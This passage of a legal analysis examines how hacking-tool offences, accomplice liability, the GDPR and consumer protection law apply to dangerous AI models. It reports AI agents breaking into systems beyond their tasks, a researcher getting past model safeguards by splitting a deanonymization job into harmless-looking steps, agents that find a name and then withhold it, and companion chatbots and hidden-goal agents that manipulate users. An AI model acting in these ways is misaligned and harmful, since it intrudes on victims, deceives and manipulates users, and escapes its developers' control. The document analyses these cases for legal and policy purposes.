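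The original developer is again safe under the German and Australian tests, because expecting someone to strip a model's safeguards is different from building the model for crime. The developer is more exposed under British law, because it clearly supplies the article, posts it openly and knows that the safeguards come off easily. It could argue that the dangerous article is the altered model, which it did not supply, but the offence also covers articles that only assist in hacking. A conviction would still be unlikely for a model that businesses and universities use widely. It would be more plausible if the developer released a model trained mainly for attacks, with little lawful use and safeguards that it knew would not last.

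| Law | Chatbot sold for hacking | General frontier model | Open-weight model: original developer | Open-weight model: person who strips it to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6, and Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if he adapts it primarily for crime |
| Germany, section 202c | Covered if the purpose shows in the design or marketing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the purpose shows |
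| UK, section 3A | Covered | Arguable on belief, but unlikely | Arguable on belief, and somewhat stronger | Covered |
| Australia, sections 478.3 and 478.4 | Covered if the seller intends a Division 477 offence | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if he intends a Division 477 offence |
| US, CFAA | No tool offence, but the seller may be an accomplice | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered until he attempts or conspires to hack |

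### When is a supplier an accomplice?

If a user commits a hacking offence, prosecutors can consider whether the model's supplier aided and abetted it. American criminal law punishes an accomplice like the main offender, but only if the accomplice knew of the crime and intended to help it succeed. The Supreme Court has recently applied similar principles in civil cases against companies whose products criminals used.

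*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the platforms had treated ISIS much like everyone else. In 2025, the Court also rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, partly because Mexico did not allege that the makers treated unlawful buyers differently from lawful ones.

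*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. In about two years, Cox received 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. According to Sony, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

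Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority in Cox seemingly rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeal courts had used for over 50 years. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the new rule too narrow. Mondaq quotes her objection that the rule would let a provider knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated material.

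The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks *Cox* could have implications for generative AI services. *Cox* is a copyright case and does not control a hacking prosecution, but a developer's lawyers would cite it. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, and its developer does not usually encourage hacking. A chatbot sold for crime would fail both parts of the majority's test.

An important difference between AI companies and Cox is that an AI developer can often read a user's requests and close the account. Cox could not see what its customers were doing or tell which person in a household was responsible, and Sotomayor relied heavily on that lack of knowledge. She also gave the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The law can treat that person as intending to help. If a developer's staff have identified a user who is breaking into a hospital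 and keep serving him, their position is much closer to the gun supplier's than to Cox's.

In Britain, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence for someone to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that their action will assist it. The offence applies even if the crime never happens. Acting reasonably is a defence. Knowing only that some unidentified customer will eventually misuse a model is probably too vague for this offence, and releasing a useful product with sensible safeguards would often be reasonable.

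### PauseAI's referral of OpenAI

In July 2025, Mark Brown, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI, referred OpenAI to the Australian Federal Police over a model's dangerous capabilities, though the concern was biological weapons, not hacking. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT agent, its first product rated "high" for biological and chemical capability. Information Age reports that the group relied on the Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 and, in a letter to the attorney-general, accused OpenAI of recklessly "aiding" potential crime under the Criminal Code.

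Brown called OpenAI's safety documents "a confession". The documents reported that outside testers had found new capabilities useful to a malicious actor, and that the agent had partly succeeded in a test of whether it could help someone evade controls to obtain a pathogen. But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the model's mistakes could set back semi-experienced users by months. Toby Walsh, the AI scientist who later called for OpenAI's prosecution over Medicare, doubted that the models revealed more than a good internet search.

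The referral was legally weak. The 1976 Act punishes developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, and OpenAI had done none of these things. Aiding under the Criminal Code requires somebody else to have committed the offence, and PauseAI did not point to anyone who had. The supplier must also intend its conduct to aid an offence, although it can be liable if it was only reckless about which offence the other person would commit.

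The police declined to comment. According to a PauseAI page that lists its campaigns up to February 2026, the group was still waiting for a response from the police and the attorney-general. No charge has been made public.

Later reporting makes the group's concern look more serious. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons and received detailed, workable answers. But the reporting doesn't show that any of those users committed an offence or that anyone at OpenAI meant to help, and a prosecutor would need to prove both.

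### Could tool offences police releases?

Supporters of using these offences against developers can point out that the offences don't require a victim, and that the threat of prison might make executives more careful than a fine would. Australia also had few alternatives in 2025, when Good Ancestors noted that no regulation there required anyone to assess models for dangerous information or prohibited the release of models that posed such risks.

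The objection is that any test broad enough to cover a frontier model would also cover ordinary security tools, since a network scanner or password cracker is far more specialised for breaking in than a general-purpose chatbot. In 2007, soon after Germany adopted section 202c, a computer magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's IT security agency for promoting the password cracker John the Ripper (Feil Rechtsanwälte, *Hacker-Paragraph*, 2007). Stuckenberg, an expert who advised the German parliament on the bill, warned in *Stellungnahme* that criminals can use even harmless everyday programs, so a program's mere suitability for crime must not be enough for liability. British security researchers have complained that prosecutors' guidance does not give them certainty.

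Relying on belief under section 3A would create a further problem for AI, because the best evidence of what a developer believed would be its own safety tests and published reports. A company that tested nothing would be harder to convict, and staying silent about risks could be legally safer than disclosing them. PauseAI gave OpenAI some credit for its transparency and asked about competitors that were "saying nothing at all" about their risks.

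## What can data protection authorities do about a dangerous model?

A data protection authority can fine a company and order it to stop running a model, even if nobody meant any harm. An order from Italy's authority made ChatGPT unavailable to Italian users for about four weeks in 2023. But an authority can act only where personal data is involved, so it can do a good deal about a model that unmasks anonymous writers but almost nothing about one that breaks into a server full of engineering drawings.

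The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Britain kept a near copy after leaving the EU.

### How a model comes under the GDPR

Data protection law most obviously applies to training. Developers copy huge amounts of text from websites, including names, forum posts and old news stories. Copying personal data counts as processing it, so a developer needs a lawful ground. It can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interests". To do this, it must have a real and lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. A court in Cologne accepted this argument in May 2025 and let Meta train on adult users' public posts.

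Data about health, religion, sexuality and other sensitive subjects is covered by stricter rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. Taken literally, the ruling would make most web scraping unlawful, but authorities have not enforced it that strictly.

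A model's answers can also contain personal data, true or false. In 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained that ChatGPT had mixed correct details about his family with a false claim that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes does not clearly satisfy that requirement.

An agent collects more data as it works. If a recruiter tells an agent to research job applicants, each profile it opens and stores is a new act of processing. The recruiter will normally be the controller.

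### Bans, deletion and fines

Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand documents, enter premises and inspect systems. If they find a breach of the regulation, or expect one, they can issue a warning or reprimand, order the company to comply or to erase data, and limit or ban the processing, temporarily or permanently.

The ban is the strongest of these powers. Legally, it stops only the use of personal data, but a public chatbot cannot run without handling what its users type, so in practice a ban takes the service offline. A ban would have much less effect on a laboratory that runs a model only on its own test machines.

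The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion in the previous year, that is €400 million. The maximums are half as high for breaches of the rules on security and on reporting intrusions, so the same developer could be fined up to €200 million.

The Court of Justice held in 2023 that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2026 because the regulator had never considered whether the company was negligent, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. This is still a much lower bar than in the hacking offences, because negligence is enough and the authority does not have to show that any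 manager knew of the breach.

The GDPR also contains something close to a check before release. If a company's processing of personal data is likely to endanger people's rights, it must assess the risks in advance. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the authority before it starts processing, and the authority can then use any of its Article 58 powers. But the assessment is limited to risks that arise from the use of personal data, so it would not normally cover a model's ability to find software flaws.

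### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a trained model still contains personal data, storing or selling it counts as processing personal data, and an authority can regulate the model directly. Otherwise, the authority can regulate only the training and the model's later inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the narrower view in a July 2024 discussion paper. Training splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reflect how those tokens relate to one another. A name like Müller is split up in this way, and the commissioner argued that the model keeps no record of any particular Müller. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people cannot demand that a developer remove their data from it. Unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful either.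 People would keep their rights over prompts and answers, and the training would still need a legal basis.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, disagreed five months later. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a response to questions from the Irish authority, it said that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the parameters contain no readable records. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about individuals, or of getting such data from ordinary queries, is insignificant. The test covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to decide case by case, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

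The EDPB has the better argument, and an experiment from October 2026 supports it. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked models to name the people behind 822 synthetic interviews that drew on the public details of real people. Three open-weight models named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews without any web search, so the information must have come from the models. Hamburg would reply that personal data exist only once the model produces an answer. This seems artificial when anyone who has the model can produce that answer.

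The dispute matters most when the training was unlawful. Suppose a developer scrapes a forum for cancer patients without a lawful ground. If the model retains the patients' data and the developer runs it, the EDPB wants authorities to ask whether training and running serve separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the later use. A bank that licenses the model should first check how the developer got the data, and in particular whether a court or authority has found a breach. If the developer makes the model genuinely anonymous before running it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it unless that involves personal data, but the authority could still punish the developer for the training.

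*The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a legal commentary, says that authorities can order a company to delete training data and even the model. Deleting the model would be the most drastic remedy in existing law for a dangerous model, but no authority is known to have used it on a frontier model. The remedy also depends on how the developer got its data, not on how dangerous the model is, and removing patients' data from a model that is good at hacking would not make it any worse at hacking.

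### What Italy did to ChatGPT

Italy's authority, the Garante, has gone furthest. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. On 11 April, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made specified changes. The service returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

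*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. In a later version of the study with more than 36,000 users, the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks. The ban put pressure on OpenAI, but it was disruptive at first and determined users could evade it.

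In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Its main finding was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach and for not checking users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period.

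In Tribunale di Roma (2026), a single judge annulled the whole of the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had taken it. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened the penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed by then. The judge held that the case should have moved to Ireland because no authority had yet made a final decision.

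The judge did not rule on any of the accusations, so whether OpenAI's training was lawful remains undecided. The judgment also does not affect the emergency power. In urgent cases, the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, even if another country's authority is in the lead. Italy could therefore probably repeat the 2023 ban, but a lasting ban or a large fine on OpenAI would have to go through the Irish authority. That authority has been willing to act against an AI developer, and went to court in 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

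The Garante has fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, as well as OpenAI, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the OpenAI penalty as Europe's only fine over generative AI. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, saying that the app posed risks to children and emotionally fragile people, gave minors unsuitable replies and did not check ages. It conditionally suspended the order that June. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the age checks were still inadequate and the company had not identified a proper legal basis. It also opened an inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

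Replika is the clearest case of an authority using data protection law against a harm close to manipulation. But the fine was for processing data without a legal basis, poor privacy information and weak age checks. A companion app that complied on all three points could still make lonely adults dependent on it, and authorities would have much less to use against it under the GDPR. The Garante used the same emergency power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025.

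### Models that unmask people

Models can now work out who wrote an anonymous text, which used to take a skilled investigator hours. The GDPR fits this dangerous capability very well.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific published works, using ordinary models with web search. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

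In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers used a model to summarise each person's posts and remove direct identifiers, then told an agent to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and was right 90% of the time when it gave a name. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. The success rate would therefore probably be lower for a careful whistleblower.

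Models can also expose people by working out where a photograph was taken. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs, and it located 60% of them to within a mile.

Removing names from a text does little to stop models identifying the people in it. In Wen and Li's experiment, the five strongest set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of interviewees. Wen and Li then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified the interviewee in 85% of them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents sometimes linked records to real people during innocent tasks, without being told to identify anyone.

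These results extend the reach of the GDPR, one of the few statutes written before modern AI that apply to more cases as models improve. Whether a text counts as personal data depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, including the cost, the time and the available technology. When identification took an expert a day, a publisher could plausibly claim that redacted interviews were anonymous. That claim is hard to maintain when identification costs $4 a person, so more of the text that companies hold and sell is now personal data.

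Someone who uses an agent to name an anonymous critic becomes a controller and will rarely have a lawful ground for processing the critic's data. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, and a stalker who told nobody might try to rely on that exemption, but an employer or a data broker could not. The company that provides the tool cannot rely on it either, and an authority will find it much easier to pursue that company than thousands of users who each spend a few dollars. Authorities have taken this approach before, for example by fining the face-search company Clearview AI.

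Even if a model refuses to name people, its refusal does not undo any earlier breach of the GDPR, which covers collecting and combining data as well as disclosing them. When Wen and Li added a privacy instruction, the share of interviewees in the sample whom the agent correctly named fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. To check for this, an authority would have to inspect the agent's search records, which Article 58 allows.

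### Decisions without a human

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or a job. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

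The Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an AI system for ranking tenants could be responsible under Article 22 if landlords simply follow the ranking.

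Article 22 suits an agent that handles insurance claims or dismissals without human review, but it fits other dangers poorly. A chatbot that persuades someone to empty their savings account has not made a decision about them, and a company can often avoid the article by having a person give real consideration to each case. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also loosened Britain's version.

### When an agent takes the data

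The break-ins of 2026 show the limits of data protection law. The agent in the Medicare portal apparently saw no personal data, so a privacy regulator would have had no breach to pursue. The same would be true if an agent stole a chemical formula or shut down a power station without accessing customer records.

The GDPR probably applied to the Hugging Face incident, since a stolen credential that belongs to a named employee is personal data. But its duties would then fall mainly on Hugging Face, the victim. Under Article 33, a controller must report a breach to its authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. The authority can also investigate whether the controller's security was good enough, and the Court of Justice has held that the controller must prove that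 it was.

OpenAI was responsible for the March 2023 leak because it involved OpenAI's own service and users' data. When its agent gets into another organisation's server, Article 33 of the GDPR does not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone. Victims do not always notice such intrusions, as Anthropic's test incidents showed, and a victim's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach does not start until it finds out.

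Australian privacy law works the same way. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains that the entity holding the information must take reasonable steps to protect it and quickly assess a suspected breach. The people affected could sue the AI company under a new statutory claim for serious invasions of privacy, but Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could get evidence of the company's conduct or recklessness.

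An authority could reach the developer by treating it as a controller of the data its agent took. The developer would say that nobody there decided why or how to use the data, since the agent broke into a system its operators had not chosen and took data they did not want. The authority could reply that the developer chose the task and the tool, that EU judges have interpreted "controller" broadly enough to cover parties that never see the data, and that otherwise nobody would be the controller, because the agent is not a person. I expect courts to split on whether the developer was a controller at the moment of the break-in.

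The authority has a stronger argument about the data the developer keeps afterwards. Laboratories record what their agents do, so if an agent copies a file of patients' names, the names may end up in the developer's logs. Because the developer decides to keep the logs and how to use them, it is the controller of that copy. It must then secure the data and have a lawful ground for keeping them. Under Article 14, it must normally also tell the people concerned, within a month, that it holds information about them from another source. There are exceptions, for instance if telling them would take disproportionate effort. No authority has yet applied Article 14 to a runaway agent, but it comes closer than Article 33 to making the developer disclose what happened.

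Even then, an authority could fine the developer for negligently handling the names in the log file, but the GDPR gives it no power to regulate the model's ability to break into computer systems.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon weaken parts of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postponed duties under the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still a proposal.

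The EU's member states, which negotiate in the Council, changed their position during the negotiations. The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that it would not cover information held by a company that could not itself identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal* (2026) reports that a February draft removed this change. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, that draft also appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that in April the governments still opposed a new article that would let developers rely on legitimate interests for AI training. By 21 October, when they agreed their negotiating position, they had restored the article as Article 88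 bis.

| Subject | GDPR now | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI development and use | Legitimate interests possible, but disputed | Article 88 bis expressly allows reliance on legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed if incidental. The company must delete what it finds or, if it can't, keep it out of the model's answers |
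| Pseudonymised data, with names replaced by codes | Personal data for anyone who can reasonably identify the person | Not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person |
| Reporting a breach to the authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | Only if a high risk is likely |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours |

These details come from KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary of the Council's text. None of them is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which it must negotiate with the Council. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) described the camps in Parliament as far apart.

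The privacy group noyb's *AI* calls Article 88 bis a "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail. But KIberblick notes that the usual weighing of interests remains, because it is part of the legitimate interests ground. The weighing would probably survive in court, but an authority would find it harder to win against a developer whose activity the statute expressly mentions. That would greatly weaken the Garante's objection that OpenAI and Luka had no proper legal basis.

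Latvia raised a different objection in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March, saying that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, which has let authorities apply the regulation to AI.

The rule on pseudonymised data may also be less lenient than it looks, because it depends on the recipient being unable to identify anyone, and a recipient with a good search agent can identify many people.

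The change to breach reporting matters most for runaway agents. Under current law, if an agent got into a company's server and read a few staff passwords, the company would normally have to tell its data protection authority. Under the Council's text, the company could decide that the risk was not high and not report the breach, and the agent's developer would still have no clear duty to report it.

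## Does consumer protection law reach manipulation and false safety claims?

Data protection law gave Italy's authority no direct way to act on the risk that Replika would make lonely people dependent on it. Consumer protection law comes closer to addressing that harm, since it governs how a business treats its customers. It deals well with false statements about a model, including safety claims. It is less reliable against emotional pressure, and it does not cover persuasion unrelated to a product.

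### What a regulator has to show

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC set out the test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the Act in 1994. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a rule on misleading practices that resembles the American rule on deception, but its rule on aggressive practices has no close American counterpart.

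| Test | What the regulator must show |
|---|---|
| Deception (FTC Act) | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product |
| Unfairness (FTC Act) | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it |
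| Aggressive practice (EU directive) | Harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and leads him, or is likely to lead him, to a transactional decision he would not otherwise have made |

None of these tests requires intent. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or people with an illness, the FTC judges deception from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. For unfairness, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would therefore probably not find a companion chatbot unfair just because it left its users miserable, but probably would if it encouraged self-harm.

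The directive's average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and such a person is hard to manipulate. The EU's Court of Justice softened this standard in *Compass Banca* (2024) by accepting that an average consumer's decisions may be affected by cognitive biases. If a practice is likely to affect only a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, courts judge it by the average member of that group.

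Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Knowingly exploiting a serious misfortune, such as a bereavement, is one factor in finding it. The directive also bans some practices outright, including telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless the consumer buys. A companion app that begs a user not to cancel, saying it would otherwise cease to exist, comes close to this.

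### Testing two experiments

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited 1,200 user farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found manipulative replies to 37% of them. Some replies accused the user of leaving too soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as neutral ones, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

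An American regulator would struggle to bring a case against a chat app that tells users, "Please don't go, I need you." The message is false when software writes it, but most adults know that. A few extra minutes of chat are not a substantial injury, and the user can close the app. The case would be stronger if the app targeted teenagers, or if such messages led users to spend heavily on subscriptions.

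European law fits better. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use an online service as a possible transactional decision, so a regulator need not show that anyone paid. An app that someone has confided in for months arguably has power over them, and its maker can foresee that many users are lonely. The experiments used short chats, though, so they do not measure the effect on people with a long attachment to an app, who would matter most in a real case.

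In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people choose between options in financial or emotional scenarios, with advice from an AI agent. One group got a neutral agent, a second got an agent with a hidden goal of steering them to a harmful option, and a third got an agent with the same goal and a set of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, 62% of people with the hidden-goal agent and 60% with the tactical agent moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% with the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42%, 42% and 13%.

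A retailer that ran the hidden-goal agent and got the financial result would probably meet all the tests for deception. The shopper believes the advice is for her benefit, the concealed aim would matter to any reasonable buyer, and it affects what she buys. In the EU, hiding the commercial purpose of a message can be a misleading omission. In the US, the practice could also be unfair if the shopper loses real money, because she can't avoid a bias she doesn't know about. The tactics made no measurable difference, so a regulator would only have to find the hidden goal, not analyse the psychology. The sample was small, however, and the choices were hypothetical.

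Consumer protection law is much harder to apply to the emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a friend. The advice may do real damage, but the person's only choice about a product is whether to keep using the app.

### The FTC and the Rytr order

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from users' engagement. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, although such a study can precede a case.

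The FTC's boldest attempt to use section 5 against an AI capability was its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for drafting customer reviews. According to the FTC's complaint of September 2024, a user could enter a few words and get a review full of invented details, and some users had generated thousands. The FTC argued that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive and that the service was unfair in itself. The settlement required Rytr to stop selling any service for generating reviews, but the FTC has since abandoned the case.

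Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the tool had honest uses and that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a false review. After Ferguson became chair, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for deception or unfairness.

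The politics had changed, but the legal objection was serious. Unfairness requires actual or likely injury, which a tool that could write fake reviews does not necessarily cause. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of unfairness against a company whose software let people create cheques without proving that they owned the bank account. Fraudsters had used it on a huge scale, and the company knew. Under the FTC's current reading, a frontier model that can manipulate people does not break section 5 until there is evidence that it is hurting them or is likely to.

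The agency has nevertheless subpoenaed two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* includes an FTC spokesperson's confirmation that the October subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations, but quotes no legal theory. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened.

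Even if the FTC wins a case, its remedies are limited. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers. Europe's rules are stricter. For some cross-border breaches, EU countries must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. Britain's consumer authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

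### The states

American states have been more aggressive, using their own consumer statutes, which often carry penalties for each violation. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about children and chatbots (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on its business practices and its effects on users (TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety* reports a subpoena from New York).

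Florida had already sued on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's record. Florida objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business did not disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes. Altman had promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court might dismiss that as puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers are easier to challenge, because evidence can prove them false.

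Florida also sued Altman personally, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Suing a chief executive is far easier in this kind of case than in a hacking case, because Florida only has to connect him to the company's practices, not to a particular break-in. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

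On 14 October, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable adults, and has coached people to kill themselves. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the alleged harms may all predate that version.

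Texas followed on 23 October, when its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online safety. Much of the language matches Florida's, and a sentence in Paxton's press release about mass shooters, suicides and addicted minors repeats the Florida complaint almost word for word. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate backed by Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, and that Texas had taken no action over deepfake pornography made with Musk's Grok.

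Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the allegation closest to manipulation, that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust and keep them engaged. This turns a vague complaint about emotional dependence into an allegation that the product made a false statement. To win under a test like the FTC's, Texas would need examples in which ChatGPT claimed feelings to people who could reasonably believe it, such as a young child or an adult whose delusion OpenAI's own systems had detected. A generally warm tone probably doesn't count as a representation.

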